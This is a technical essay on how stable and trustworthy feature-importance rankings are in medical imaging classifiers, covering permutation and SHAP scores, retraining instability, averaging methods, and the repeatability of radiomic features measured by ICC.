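*An Anatomically Guided and Optimization-Refined Radiomics Framework for Opportunistic Osteoporosis Assessment* (Mahatthanatrakul, Klinsuwan et al., 2026) applied group shuffling to a classifier that looks for weakened bone in MRI scans of the spine. The classifier is a support vector machine rather than an ensemble, but group shuffling works the same way for any model. The study divided 546 features into five groups and shuffled each group 200 times among 27 held-out patients. It measured the loss of performance by AUC, the share of normal–abnormal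 pairs of patients that the model puts in the right order, and by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares predicted with true classes. It also calculated SHAP-style values for whole groups, which is easy because five groups form only 32 combinations.

| Group | Features | Loss of AUC (± standard deviation) | Loss of MCC | Mean absolute Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | 304 | 0.098 ± 0.096 | 0.143 | 0.375 |
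| Frequency | 120 | 0.086 ± 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.169 |
| Intensity statistics | 62 | 0.012 ± 0.024 | 0.040 | 0.073 |
| Structure (edges and gradients) | 32 | 0.014 ± 0.021 | 0.006 | 0.049 |
| Shape | 28 | 0.003 ± 0.021 | 0.006 | 0.055 |

Mahatthanatrakul and colleagues conclude that the model relies mainly on texture and frequency features, and that the methods rank the groups consistently. Texture comes first in all three columns, but the order of the other groups varies. Intensity statistics come second by MCC, and frequency drops to third.

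The differences are also small for so few patients. With 6 normal and 21 abnormal patients, there are 126 normal-abnormal pairs, so the 0.012 gap in AUC between texture and frequency amounts to one or two pairs. The standard deviations cover only the variation between shuffles, and a different set of 27 patients would add more. It is also unclear what "abnormal" means, because only osteoporosis is defined as positive in the methods section, while the results also include osteopenia, a milder loss of bone.

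Group size also complicates the ranking. Texture has more than half of the features, so it has more opportunities to influence the model. Dividing each group's Shapley value by its number of features would put shape first and texture fourth, but that order would also be unfair because it penalises a group for containing duplicates. It is best to read a group score as the model's dependence on all the features in the group, and to report the number of features beside it.

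This study groups features by type of formula, but features from different groups can still be correlated. Perniciano and colleagues describe three features of breast ultrasound images that belong to different families of formulas but all follow the overall brightness of the image. If one family is shuffled, the classifier can still get the brightness from the others, so dilution affects the scores of whole groups. This could explain the low score for intensity statistics in the spine study, since many texture and frequency features also change with intensity.

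Groups based on correlation would avoid this. For the stacked sickle-cell classifier, a researcher could cluster all 103 shape and texture features by rank correlation and shuffle each cluster across the 1,440 new cells. At the stack's speed, five shuffles of a cluster would take about a quarter of a second, plus the time to rearrange the data. The researcher would still have to use judgement to choose the clustering threshold. A strict threshold would group only near-duplicates and leave some substitutes outside the group, while a loose one could merge length, roundness and size into a single score. Because the shuffles are so quick, the researcher could report the scores at several thresholds.

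## Whether the ranking survives retraining

A feature ranking is stable if it changes little when someone retrains the model or resamples the data. If a forest can split on circularity or on shape with the same result, which one scores higher depends on chance, and retraining may reverse their order. Hospitals update their software, so a haematologist who has learned that a classifier depends mostly on circularity may be wrong about the next version, even if both are equally accurate.

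### Where the changes come from

A feature ranking can change even when the model stays the same, because permutation importance shuffles values at random and many versions of SHAP estimate their values from a random sample of reference cases. Retraining with a different random seed can also change the ranking, since the seed determines choices such as which cases each tree trains on. Resampling the patients changes the data themselves. Switching to another type of model or importance score can also change the ranking, but those differences are not noise, so repeating the calculation does not average them out.

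Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, measured several of these sources on the Wisconsin breast cancer data, whose 30 features form 435 pairs. They counted a pair as unstable if its order differed in more than 10% of comparisons between models.

| What changed | Model | Score | Unstable pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 50 reference cases | Neural network | SHAP | 11% |
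| Only the training patients | Boosted trees | SHAP | 10% |
| Only the seed | Boosted trees | SHAP | 15% and 23% in two experiments |
| Seed, training patients and test patients | Boosted trees | SHAP | 37% and 41% in two experiments |
| Seed, training patients and test patients | Boosted trees | Permutation importance | 91% |
| The network, retrained 20 times | Neural network | SHAP | 87% |

The seed seems to affect the ranking more than the choice of patients does here, but the comparison understates the effect of changing patients. Each training sample contained 80% of the same dataset, so any two samples shared about four fifths of their cases. A new group of patients from another hospital would differ far more.

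When Caraker and colleagues turned off the boosting program's random sampling of rows and features, the program gave identical rankings in all 50 runs. Adding a few patients could still change the ranking.

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of retraining from the noise in SHAP's sampling, using explanations of single predictions. Retraining generally changed the explanations more on the two smaller datasets, with 392 and 988 cases, while sampling noise changed them more on two datasets of about 45,000 cases. Most medical imaging studies are closer in size to the smaller datasets, so retraining is the first thing to check. Sampling noise is also easy to avoid for tree ensembles, because TreeSHAP gives the same values every time for the same model and reference cases.

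Explanations can vary little between runs and still be wrong. A common shortcut, replacing the reference cases with a few cluster averages, greatly reduced the variation between runs in tests by Hwang and colleagues. On one of the large datasets, however, 78% to 90% of the resulting explanations differed from those based on all the training cases by more than the study's threshold for the top three features.

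### Two measures that can disagree

Spearman correlation compares two complete rankings. For n features without ties, it is

Spearman correlation = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the number of places a feature moves between the rankings. It is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Jaccard overlap compares only the tops of the rankings:

Jaccard overlap = features in both lists / features in at least one list

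It runs from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for lists with the same members, in any order.

Spearman correlation and top-five overlap can differ sharply when they compare the same two rankings. Suppose retraining swaps the top five of the 121 sickle-cell features with the next five and leaves the rest in place. Ten features move five places each, so the sum of squared rank changes, Σd², is 250 and the Spearman correlation is 1 − 1,500 / 1,771,440, or about 0.999. The Jaccard overlap of the two top-five lists is 0. Now suppose the top five stay in place and the other 116 features fall into a random order. The overlap is 1, but the Spearman correlation averages about 0.12.

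Real rankings show the same conflict. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, trained six kinds of model to predict whether medical supplies would travel by air or by surface. They retrained each one 20 times and ranked its 47 features by SHAP values. A linear model had the most stable full ranking, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.76 to 0.79 for the forest and the boosted trees. But those two ensembles had the most stable top five features, with overlaps of 0.76 and 0.80. Most of their instability was among low-ranked features that hardly mattered.

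Comparing different kinds of model gave the opposite result. The Spearman correlations were between 0.83 and 0.98, largely because the models gave low ranks to the same useless features. The top-five lists overlapped by only 0.44 on average, and by 0.11 for one pair of models, whose lists had one feature in common.

A clinician will probably read only the top of a ranking, so Jaccard overlap is usually the more relevant measure. But it is crude, because replacing one feature in a list of five lowers it to 4/6, or 0.67, whether the lost feature dropped to sixth place or to last. It also counts related features, such as circularity and shape, as different.

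### The forest and the tree from 2020

The 2020 sickle-cell study offers a small test of how much the type of model matters. Petrović and colleagues published the top fifteen features of their random forest and the top twenty of a single decision tree:

| List | Features |
|---|---|
| Both (7) | R factor, aspect ratio, roundness, minor axis, smallest Feret diameter, Hu moment 3, skewness |
| Forest only (8) | Elongation, circularity, shape, compactness, Hu moments 1, 2 and 7, first Fourier descriptor |
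| Tree only (13) | Area-equivalent diameter, radius of the smallest enclosing circle, major axis, Hu moment 5, solidity, two versions of homogeneity, correlation, energy, contrast, kurtosis, mean blue, mean lightness |

The two lists share 7 of their 28 distinct features, a Jaccard overlap of 0.25. Two random lists of these lengths would share two or three features, an overlap of about 0.08. The unequal lengths don't explain the low overlap, since cutting the tree's list to its first fifteen features gives 6/24, also 0.25.

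Part of the disagreement arises only because some features appear under two names. Compactness duplicates roundness, which is in both lists, and the forest's list contains both circularity and its duplicate, shape. Merging the exact duplicates raises the overlap to 7/26, or 0.27. Elongation is also closely related to aspect ratio, and a single tree that has already split on one gains little from the other.

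The rest looks like a real difference. The tree's list has seven texture features and two colour features, and the forest's has one texture feature and no colour features. The paper nevertheless states that for both models "only shape/geometric and texture features were selected".

Before any feature selection, the tree mistook normal cells for deformed ones, or the reverse, in 45 of the 809 held-out cases, and the forest did so in 44. The SDS-score therefore gave almost no reason to prefer either model, but the choice would have greatly changed the account of what distinguishes the cells.

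### Why a ranking cannot have everything

Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. A Rashomon set is a set of models that are about equally accurate but may work differently. Caraker and colleagues prove that disagreement within such a set limits what any ranking can achieve. Their theorem concerns three properties:

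- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever the first scores higher in that model.
- A ranking is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure could produce.
- A ranking is complete if it puts every pair of features in order, without ties.

A feature ranking cannot be complete, stable and faithful if two models order a pair of features differently. Suppose one model scores circularity above shape and another scores shape above circularity. A complete ranking must place one feature above the other, say circularity above shape. If the ranking is stable, it keeps that order for both models, but to be faithful to the second model it must place shape above circularity. If the ranking places shape first instead, it is unfaithful to the first model.

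Caraker and colleagues' proof, which they checked by computer, assumes that training can produce two models that rank the features in opposite orders. The proof does not require the models to be equally accurate, but the result would matter much less if they weren't, because a developer could keep the better one. They therefore give a reason to expect equal accuracy. If two features have interchangeable roles in the data, swapping these two inputs in any model that scores the first feature higher produces a model that is just as accurate on average and scores the second higher.

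The result follows almost immediately from the assumption, since one list can't match two models that disagree. The practical question is how often equally good models disagree. The paper's abstract describes the ranking of any correlated pair as a coin flip, but its experiments show that this is too strong. In the Wisconsin data, the average area of the cell nuclei and the average number of dents in their outlines have a correlation of 0.82, yet their order changed in only 2% of comparisons because one clearly mattered more than the other. The perimeter and area of the largest nuclei have a correlation of 0.98 and nearly equal SHAP scores, and their order changed in 48% of comparisons. A ranking is unreliable when two features are both strongly correlated and similarly important.

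The theorem also does not limit the ranking of a single, fixed model. That ranking can be both faithful and complete, but it may not apply after the model is retrained.

### Why boosting is more exposed than a forest

In boosting, each tree trains on the error that the earlier trees left. Suppose two features predict the outcome equally well and have a correlation of ρ. The first tree splits on whichever looks slightly better in its sample. That split accounts for much of what the two features have in common, so only a share 1 − ρ² of the second feature's variation is still new to the later trees. From this, Caraker and colleagues derive how many splits each feature should receive over T trees:

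first feature: T / (2 − ρ²)

second feature: (1 − ρ²) T / (2 − ρ²)

The ratio of the first feature's splits to the second's is 1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the two features. With a correlation of 0.9 and 100 trees, the first feature gets 84 splits and the second gets 16. If a different seed had led the first tree to split on the other feature, the counts would be reversed.

The imbalance was much smaller in simulations. At the same correlation, the ratio was about 2 for single-split trees and 1.3 for trees three levels deep, instead of the predicted 5.3. The single-split ratio is lower than predicted mainly because one split captures only about 64% of the variation in a normally distributed feature, so the first tree captures only part of the shared information. Correcting the formula for this gives 1 / (1 − 0.64 × 0.81), or about 2.1.

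Each tree in a random forest is trained without using the other trees' errors. If each of 300 trees is equally likely to use either of two equally good features, each feature is used in about 150 trees, give or take nine. The ratio between the two counts approaches 1 as the forest grows.

This makes a forest's scores fairer, but it does not settle the order of the features. One of two tied features will still score slightly higher, and a forest trained on other patients may reverse them. However, the reader can see from the scores whether two features are nearly tied, as at 0.101 and 0.099, or well separated, as at 0.16 and 0.04. A published list without scores, such as the forest's top fifteen from the 2020 sickle-cell study, does not let the reader check this.

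Adding trees to a forest also averages out the effect of the seed, but not of the choice of patients. Caraker and colleagues did not test their prediction about forests experimentally. In the freight study, the top five features of the boosted trees were slightly more stable than those of the forest, so the theoretical difference may matter little in practice.

### How common instability is

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted models on each of 77 public datasets and looked at every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5. In 52 of the datasets (68%), at least one such pair changed its order in more than 10% of the models. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more. Six of the nine health-related datasets had an unstable pair.

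The paper calls 68% a conservative lower bound because 20 models are too few to detect every unstable pair. A pair that truly reverses in 10% of models would cross the threshold only 32% of the time. But the test can also flag stable pairs. A pair that reverses in 5% of models should count as stable, yet it has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold. With 50 such independent pairs, the chance that at least one crosses is about 98%. Since one pair is enough to count a whole dataset as unstable, the 93% figure for larger datasets is little evidence of how much of each ranking is unreliable.

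The Wisconsin results are more informative because they include the number of unstable feature pairs. Of the 435 pairs, 41% were unstable with SHAP values and 91% with permutation importance. Caraker and colleagues attribute the gap to the larger random variation of permutation scores. Dilution probably also contributes. In the scikit-learn example with the same data, shuffling any one feature barely changed a forest's accuracy, and when all 30 scores are close to zero, their order is mostly noise.

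They also point out that 97% of the pairs with unstable SHAP rankings were unstable under permutation importance too, and conclude that correlation between features is the common cause. That is weak evidence, because 91% of all pairs were unstable under permutation importance. Better evidence is that pairs that reversed often under one score tended to reverse often under the other (r = 0.46).

Rankings for single predictions can be just as unstable. In a simulation of loan applications with five correlated income features, Caraker and colleagues trained 25 models and looked at 6,602 rejected applicants. For 43% of them, the top reason for the rejection depended on which model was used. A haematologist who asks why a classifier labelled a cell as a sickle cell could face the same problem.

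### Averaging over many models

The usual response to unstable rankings is to stop relying on a single model. Caraker and colleagues propose DASH, which trains many models with different seeds, calculates each feature's mean absolute SHAP value in each model, and averages these values across the models. The extra models are used only to produce the ranking, so the clinic's classifier does not change.

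On simulated data with two groups of five correlated features, rankings from single models reversed 16% to 19% of the pairs within a group, while averages over 25 models reversed 3% to 4%. The paper's summary gives a rate below 1% for 25 models, which is too optimistic given these results. Resampling only the test cases gave reversal rates of 16% to 19%, the same as for single models. An interval computed by resampling one trained model's test cases therefore does not measure how much the ranking would change with retraining.

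How many models a pair needs depends on how close the two features are. If Δ is the average gap between their scores and σ is the standard deviation of that gap over retrainings, then keeping the risk of the wrong order at 5% takes about

M = 2.71 × σ² / Δ²

models. A gap half as large as its standard deviation requires 11. For the perimeter and area of the largest nuclei in the Wisconsin data, the gap is only about 0.15 standard deviations, which requires 120.

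In the experiment, two averages disagreed on the order of that pair 45% of the time with one model each, 45% with ten, 30% with 25, and never with 50. The last figure is probably an artefact, because the experiment drew its averages from a pool of 50 models, so any two averages of 50 would contain the same models.

### Ties and intervals

An average still puts nearly equal features in some order, so it needs a rule for declaring ties. Caraker and colleagues divide the average gap by its standard error:

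Z = |average gap| / (σ / √M)

If Z is below 1.96, they report the two features as tied. Suppose five retrained forests give aspect ratio a lead over elongation of 0.10, −0.04, 0.06, −0.02 and 0.05. The average lead is 0.03 and the standard deviation is about 0.058. Dividing the standard deviation by √5 gives a standard error of about 0.026, so Z is 0.03/0.026, or about 1.15, and the features tie.

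If all the models train on the same patients, adding models shrinks the standard error until almost any difference in importance between two features is statistically significant. A thousand forests trained on the same 60 tumours could establish that one texture feature outranks another in those 60 tumours. To support a claim about other patients, the researcher has to resample the patients as well.

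A researcher could also express the uncertainty by reporting an interval for each feature's rank. This would mean retraining the sickle-cell forest 100 times on resampled patients and giving the range that covers the middle 95 of each feature's ranks. Ranges such as "aspect ratio, 1st to 4th" and "circularity, 3rd to 19th" would be more useful to a reader than the single ranks of first and tenth.

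Caraker and colleagues tested a related method that leaves two features unordered if the confidence intervals of their scores overlap. It reversed only 0.2% of the pairs it ordered when the correlation was 0.5, and 3.1% when it was 0.9, but it left nearly half of the pairs unordered. That seems a good tradeoff for most clinical purposes, since an unordered pair can't mislead anyone.

### Rewarding features that stay important

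Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, build stability into the score itself. Their procedure draws a bootstrap sample of the cases, trains a model on it, computes SHAP values for the cases left out and adds up the absolute values for each feature. After many repetitions, each feature has a whole distribution of totals. The score is

RoSHAP = (1 − P₀) × m² / s

where P₀ is the share of repetitions in which the feature's total is zero, m is the median of the other totals and s is the standard deviation of all of them. A feature with a median of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 that never drops to zero scores 50. A feature with a higher median of 12 but a standard deviation of 6, and a total of zero in a fifth of the repetitions, scores 0.8 × 144 / 6 = 19.2.

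A leukaemia dataset with 7,129 gene measurements for each of only 72 patients shows why someone might want to check a ranking by retraining. Boosted models trained on three different splits of the patients all classified their test cases perfectly, but their top three genes differed substantially. A laboratory that paid to investigate the top genes from one split could have spent its money on genes that ranked highly only because of how the patients were split.

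In a simulation with 600 cases and 1,000 features, ten of the features were informative. RoSHAP ranked eight of these ten among its top twelve, both with 1,000 repetitions and with ten. A single SHAP run ranked five in its top twelve according to the study's table (four according to the text), and gave the most informative feature a score of zero. This is encouraging, but it comes from one simulated dataset that was not designed to include groups of correlated features.

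Correlated features could be a serious problem for the score. In a boosted model, for example, all the credit for roundness, 20 units, might go to circularity in half of the repetitions and to shape in the other half. Each feature would then have a P₀ of 0.5, a median of 20 and a standard deviation of 10, so each would score 0.5 × 400 / 10 = 20. If circularity were the only roundness feature, with a total of about 20 every time and a standard deviation of 2, it would score 200. The two features score lower only because the credit switches between them. Grouping the duplicates before computing the score would prevent this.

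Xiang and colleagues resample only the data and leave the model's randomness to future work. Changing the seed in every repetition would cover both without extra computation.

### What an average leaves out

A clinic uses one model, and an average over 25 models does not describe any of them exactly. Suppose the clinic's boosted classifier relies heavily on circularity and hardly at all on shape, while the two features are tied in the average. The tie is the better answer for a researcher who wants to know what distinguishes sickle cells, but it would mislead an engineer who has discovered a fault in the circularity measurement, because the clinic's classifier would be more vulnerable to that fault than the average indicates.

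Caraker and colleagues argue that averaging discards only unreliable information, since the order of interchangeable features would change with the next retraining anyway. They are right about the next model, but in the model already in use the order is fixed and anyone can check it. They partly acknowledge this by recommending that people who debug a deployed model report its own SHAP values, with a warning about instability, alongside the average.

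The clinic could also use the average prediction of all 25 models as its classifier. The explanation would then describe the classifier that produces the diagnoses, as long as the SHAP values are averaged across the models for each prediction before taking absolute values. Each cell would take 25 times as much computation, which is practical for a forest that classifies a thousand cells in a fraction of a second.

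### Finding the noise floor with random features

A ranking can be stable even if the features near the bottom do not matter. One way to check them is to add columns of random numbers to the data, retrain the model and see how high those columns rank. If a measured feature scores no higher than the best random column, its place in the ranking is not evidence that it is useful.

In *Evaluation of the Reliability and the Performance of Magnetic Resonance Imaging Radiomics*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2023) added random features to two public sets of prostate MRI features, from 260 and 100 cases. They increased the number of random features in steps, from 5% to 100% of the number of real features, and repeated each step 20 times. Three selection methods then picked up to 20 or 50 features for a random forest or a LASSO model, which had to separate clinically significant cancers from insignificant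 ones.

The selection methods picked many random features. One method filled up to 11 of its 20 places with them on the smaller dataset, and the LASSO picked even more. But the finished models gave these features little weight. On a scale from 0 to 100%, the strongest random features had average importances of 0.47% to 1.20%, compared with 8.32% to 22.64% for the strongest real ones. A real feature that scored 1% in these models would be indistinguishable from noise, whatever its medical interpretation.

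Accuracy did not reveal the random features. The average AUC on test cases went from 0.91 to 0.93 on the larger dataset and from 0.72 to 0.67 on the smaller one, and neither change was statistically significant. Consistency did not reveal them either, since the selection method that chose the same real features most consistently also chose random features for 11 of its 20 places.

Xue and colleagues measured that consistency with a strict version of Jaccard overlap, which divides the number of features chosen in all 20 repetitions by the number chosen in at least one. A feature missing from even one list counts as not shared, so these values will be lower than averages over pairs of lists, such as those in the freight study.

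Their noise floor is an average over many repetitions, and the best random column in a single run can easily score higher. A study with one trained model should therefore add many random columns and compare its features with the highest-scoring one. Random columns are also easy to outscore, because they have no correlation with anything. A useless measurement that is correlated with a useful one can receive some of the useful one's importance and score higher than they do. Failing the test is therefore a good reason to ignore a feature, but passing it is only weak evidence that the feature is useful.

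The test would suit the sarcoma study by Correra and colleagues, which concluded that its forest needed nearly all 851 features. Adding a few hundred random columns and retraining the forest would show how many of those features score higher than noise.

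## Whether the measured features can be trusted

Calculating importance scores doesn't check whether the underlying measurements are correct. If a program measures circularity badly, it usually does so in both the training and held-out cells, so the classifier can still be accurate and circularity can still rank first. The error becomes visible only when another person, scanner or laboratory measures the same cells.

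### How one cell gets different numbers

A circular cell with a radius of 20 pixels has an area of 1,257 pixels, a perimeter of 125.7 and a circularity of 1. Suppose another program traces a slightly rougher outline that zigzags along the edge. The area stays the same, but the perimeter grows by 10% to 138.2. Because the formula squares the perimeter, circularity drops to 1 / 1.1² ≈ 0.83. The invented tree from the first section, which requires a circularity above 0.85 for "normal", would now label the cell "other".

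A ragged outline changes a cell's circularity but hardly changes its roundness, which depends on the area and the major axis. The two features can replace each other in a forest trained on clean outlines, so two forests with the same accuracy could be affected very differently by new segmentation software.

Pixel size also affects the measured features. According to *Pre-analytical reporting in AI-assisted cervical cytology*, one common slide scanner records about 0.50 micrometres per pixel and another 0.23. A red cell 7.5 micrometres wide would cover about 177 pixels on the first and 835 on the second. Converting pixels to micrometres corrects the area but not the texture measurements. Neighbouring pixels on the second scanner are less than half as far apart, so they tend to be more alike, which lowers the measured contrast. Resampling the images to a common pixel size helps, although the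 interpolation also smooths them a little.

The grey-level setting can change a texture feature even more. The sixteen-pixel patch from the first section had a contrast of 2.67 with four grey levels. If the software merges levels 1 and 2 into one level and levels 3 and 4 into another, seven of the twelve neighbour pairs differ by one level and the other five are equal. The contrast of the same patch is then 7/12, or about 0.58.

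Colour depends on both the stain and the scanner. Differences in staining time or temperature change the colour of a slide, and *Stain Normalization of Histopathological Images Based on Deep Learning* shows a set of slides that looks pink from one scanner and more purple from another. In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, the colours of sarcoma slides clustered mainly by scanner rather than by the institution that had stained them. A new scanner could therefore shift every mean blue value in a laboratory even if its staining stayed constant. In *Impact of Tissue Thickness on Computational Quantification of Features*, the measured features also varied with the thickness of the tissue slice, even though one technician had prepared all the slides in a single batch with the same equipment.

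### The intraclass correlation coefficient

The usual measure of repeatability is the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. It compares the differences between patients (or cells) with the differences between repeated measurements of the same one. *CT-based radiomics integrated model for brain metastases* gives the formula as

ICC = (MSₐ − MSₑ) / (MSₐ + (n − 1) MSₑ)

where MSₐ is the mean square between cells, MSₑ is the mean square of the measurement error and n is the number of measurements per cell. An ICC of 1 means that repeated measurements agree perfectly. An ICC near 0 means that two measurements of the same cell differ about as much as measurements of two different cells.

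In this invented example, two readers outline four cells, and the software calculates the circularity from each outline. The readers then do the same for four cells that are more alike:

| Cell | Varied cells, reader 1 | Varied cells, reader 2 | Similar cells, reader 1 | Similar cells, reader 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
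| D | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.73 |

The readers always differ by 0.04, so MSₑ is 0.0008 in both groups. MSₐ is 0.0291 for the varied cells and 0.0027 for the similar ones, which gives ICCs of 0.95 and 0.54. The measurement is equally precise in both groups, but its ICC is much lower when the cells differ less.

A feature's ICC therefore depends on the group of patients in which it is measured. *Assessing robustness of radiomic features by image perturbation* (2018) compared 4,032 features across repeat CT scans and counted a feature as robust if its ICC was at least 0.90. In 31 lung cancer patients, 73.5% of the features were robust, but in 19 head and neck cancer patients only 34.0% were. Part of the reason may be that feature values varied less among the head and neck cancer patients.

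The ICC also has several versions. If one reader's outlines always add 0.05 to the circularity, a version that measures consistency ignores the offset, while one that measures absolute agreement penalises it. Absolute agreement matters more for a trained tree, because the tree's thresholds are fixed. *EQUIP-RPT* (2026), a framework for evaluating quantitative imaging, calls for researchers to report the version and a 95% confidence interval. It lists the common labels as poor below 0.50, moderate up to 0.75, good up to 0.90 and excellent above that, but not every study uses them.

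### What repeated measurements have found

Recent studies mostly find that many features are repeatable but a substantial minority are not. Mitoi, Mititelu and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Observer Reproducibility of [18F]FDG PET/CT Radiomic Features in Primary Breast Carcinoma*, had two physicians independently outline the tumours of 42 patients. Of 107 features, 81 had an ICC of at least 0.90. The least reproducible were shape features that depend on the tumour's maximum extent, with ICCs of 0.10 to 0.25.

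This is surprising, because Neha and Shukla single out complex texture features as the most sensitive to changes in scanning and processing. The likely explanation is that a maximum depends on the outermost points of the outline. The physicians had to cut away uptake in neighbouring tissue by hand, and if one of them left a thin strip in place, it could greatly increase the tumour's measured length while hardly changing its average intensity. The categories "shape" and "texture" are too broad to use for deciding which features to trust.

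Repeat scans test whether features stay stable when the image itself changes. In *Influence of scan mode, tilt, and radiation dose on CT radiomic metrics*, 59% of the intraclass correlation coefficients (ICCs) between original and repeat CT scans were excellent and 19% were poor. Simple intensity statistics were the most repeatable. Of these, 78% had good or excellent repeatability in every trial, compared with 42% of co-occurrence features and less than 25% of the features in each of four other texture families.

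Sharma, Al-Mubarak and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility of MRI Radiomics Measurements in Men with Prostate Cancer*, compared two scans taken about a year apart in men whose cancer was clinically stable. The table gives the share of lesion features with an ICC of at least 0.5:

| Type of MRI image | Same scanner model (37 men) | Different scanner models (10 men) |
|---|---|---|
| T2-weighted | 77.6% | 56.4% |
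| Diffusion-weighted | 18.4% | 18.4% |
| Diffusion coefficient map | 25.8% | 24.9% |

Sharma and colleagues found no significant difference in the distribution of ICCs between the two groups and concluded that the measurements are robust across scanner models. Ten men are too few to support that conclusion, especially given the drop in ICCs for T2-weighted images. The low ICCs for diffusion images are more convincing, though some of the variation could come from real changes in the tissue over a year.

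Features that are repeatable on each scanner can still differ between scanners. *Multi-institutional MRI-based radiomic pilot study to measure the variations between scanner vendors* selected features that varied by less than 10% over repeated scans on the same scanner. Their raw values still differed significantly between scanners, except for two co-occurrence features. A threshold that a tree learned from one scanner's images could therefore be wrong for another's.

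Different outlines can also change which features a study selects. *Breast MRI radiomics and machine learning radiomics-based predictions of response* (2023) altered the tumour outlines and repeated the feature selection, and at most 28% of the originally selected features were selected again. Some studies now build such a test into their method. *Developing Predictive and Robust Radiomics Models for Chemotherapy Response* (2026), for example, randomly modified the outlines in its training data to imitate several readers, then used the resulting ICCs to help choose features.

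### A repeatable feature with an unrepeatable rank

Random measurement error usually lowers a feature's rank. It multiplies the feature's correlation with an outcome by about the square root of the feature's intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), so a true correlation of 0.6 appears as 0.3 if the ICC is 0.25. A medically important property can therefore rank low because the software measures it badly. But a high ICC doesn't guarantee a high rank, or even a similar rank in different models.

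In *Robust performance of deep learning for distinguishing glioblastoma from single brain metastasis*, Bae, An and colleagues (2020) reported both intraclass correlation coefficients (ICCs) and importance scores. They measured 265 features in MRI scans of 166 patients with either glioblastoma, which starts in the brain, or a metastasis, which has spread from a cancer elsewhere. A second radiologist outlined the tumours of 60 patients again to provide the ICCs. The researchers then calculated permutation importance in three models and scaled it so that the top feature in each model scored 100. The only ensemble among the three was adaptive boosting, which trains a series of models and gives more weight to cases that the earlier ones got wrong.

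| Feature | Adaptive boosting | Support vector machine | Linear discriminant | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median T2 intensity of the tumour | 15.8 | 100 | 45.9 | 0.989 |
| 10th percentile of the same intensity | 86.8 | 55.3 | 7.7 | 0.942 |
| Inverse difference (texture) | 31.6 | 1.3 | 100 | 0.995 |
| Flatness of the area around the tumour | 60.5 | 34.2 | 5.5 | 0.866 |
| Grey-level non-uniformity (texture) | 100 | Not selected | Not selected | 0.972 |

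Median intensity ranked first overall when Bae and colleagues added up the three scores. Yet each model had a different top feature, and in the boosted ensemble median intensity came seventh at best. The ICC of 0.989 for median intensity shows that two radiologists' outlines give nearly the same value, but it doesn't determine how much a model will use that value.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from correlated features. The median and the 10th percentile both describe the brightness of the same region, so the boosted ensemble may have relied on one and the support vector machine more on the other. The models also received different features, because each was paired with its own selection method.

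The ICCs test only the effect of the outlines, although the training scans also came from three different scanner models. One scanner model was used for 14 patients, 11 of whom had metastases, compared with only a third of the whole training group. A feature that varied with the scanner could therefore have gained a little importance. The boosted ensemble still reached an AUC of 0.890 at another hospital, which is some evidence that its features carry over. However, that hospital used the same scanner model as 105 of the 166 training patients, which made the test easier.

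### When unreliable features enter the top ten

Bernatz, Böth and colleagues (2023), in *Radiomics for therapy-specific head and neck squamous cell carcinoma survival prognostication*, kept poorly repeatable features to see whether their models would use them. They measured 107 features in CT scans of 157 patients and predicted survival with a random survival forest and an elastic net, a linear model that penalises large weights. For each model, they produced four feature rankings, one for all the patients and three for treatment groups, and averaged each ranking over 100 random splits of the data.

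Two texture features had an ICC below 0.4 between readers. At least one of them appeared in the top ten in three of the eight rankings, at ranks 4, 7 and 8. Bernatz and colleagues take this as a sign that most of the models were good at automatically excluding unreliable features.

The rankings give no reason to rely on a model to filter out unreliable features. If all 107 features were ranked at random, at least one of the two unreliable ones would appear in the top ten 18% of the time, or in about 1.4 of eight rankings on average. At least one would appear in the top three in fewer than one of eight. The two features therefore ranked at least as high as chance would predict, although two features are only weak evidence either way.

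Training can't directly identify features whose values depend on who outlined the image, because the training data contain only one set of outlines. If a feature happens to match the outcome in a small group of patients, the model can use it, whether or not another reader would have obtained the same values.

### Texture features that measured volume

A feature can also be perfectly repeatable and still measure something other than what its name suggests. The best-known example is a formula for predicting survival that Hugo Aerts and colleagues published in 2014. It combined four features chosen from 440: energy, compactness, grey-level non-uniformity, and grey-level non-uniformity after wavelet filtering. Other groups confirmed on new patients that the formula predicted survival, which seemed to show that a tumour's texture carries information about the patient's outcome.

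Welch, McIntosh and colleagues (2019), in *Vulnerabilities of radiomic signature development*, retested the radiomic signature on lung and head and neck cancers. They randomly rearranged each scan's voxels but kept the tumour outlines, which removed any meaningful texture but preserved the tumours' size and shape. They measured accuracy by the concordance index, the share of comparable patient pairs that the model ranks correctly by survival, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

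On the head and neck patients, the index was 0.64 with both the real and the scrambled images, and tumour volume alone also scored 0.64. Welch and colleagues concluded that the formula was a stand-in for volume.

The definitions of the features explain how this happened. Energy increases with tumour size, like the total energy feature in the cartilage study by Joham and colleagues. Grey-level non-uniformity sounds independent of size, but its standard formula is not. A run is an unbroken line of voxels with the same grey level, and

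grey-level non-uniformity = Σ (runs at each grey level)² / total number of runs

Suppose a tumour has 50, 30 and 20 runs at three grey levels. Summing the squares of these counts and dividing by the total number of runs gives (2,500 + 900 + 400) / 100 = 38. A tumour of the same tissue with twice as many runs has 100, 60 and 40, which gives 15,200 / 200 = 76. The value doubles although the texture is the same. Dividing by the number of runs again gives 0.38 for both tumours.

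In *Vulnerabilitäten bei Radiomics*, a commentary on the retest, Putz and Fietkau (2021) report that this feature's rank correlation with volume was 0.97 in one dataset and 0.99 in the other. Correcting the features for volume weakened their correlations with it, as expected, but also made them worse at predicting survival.

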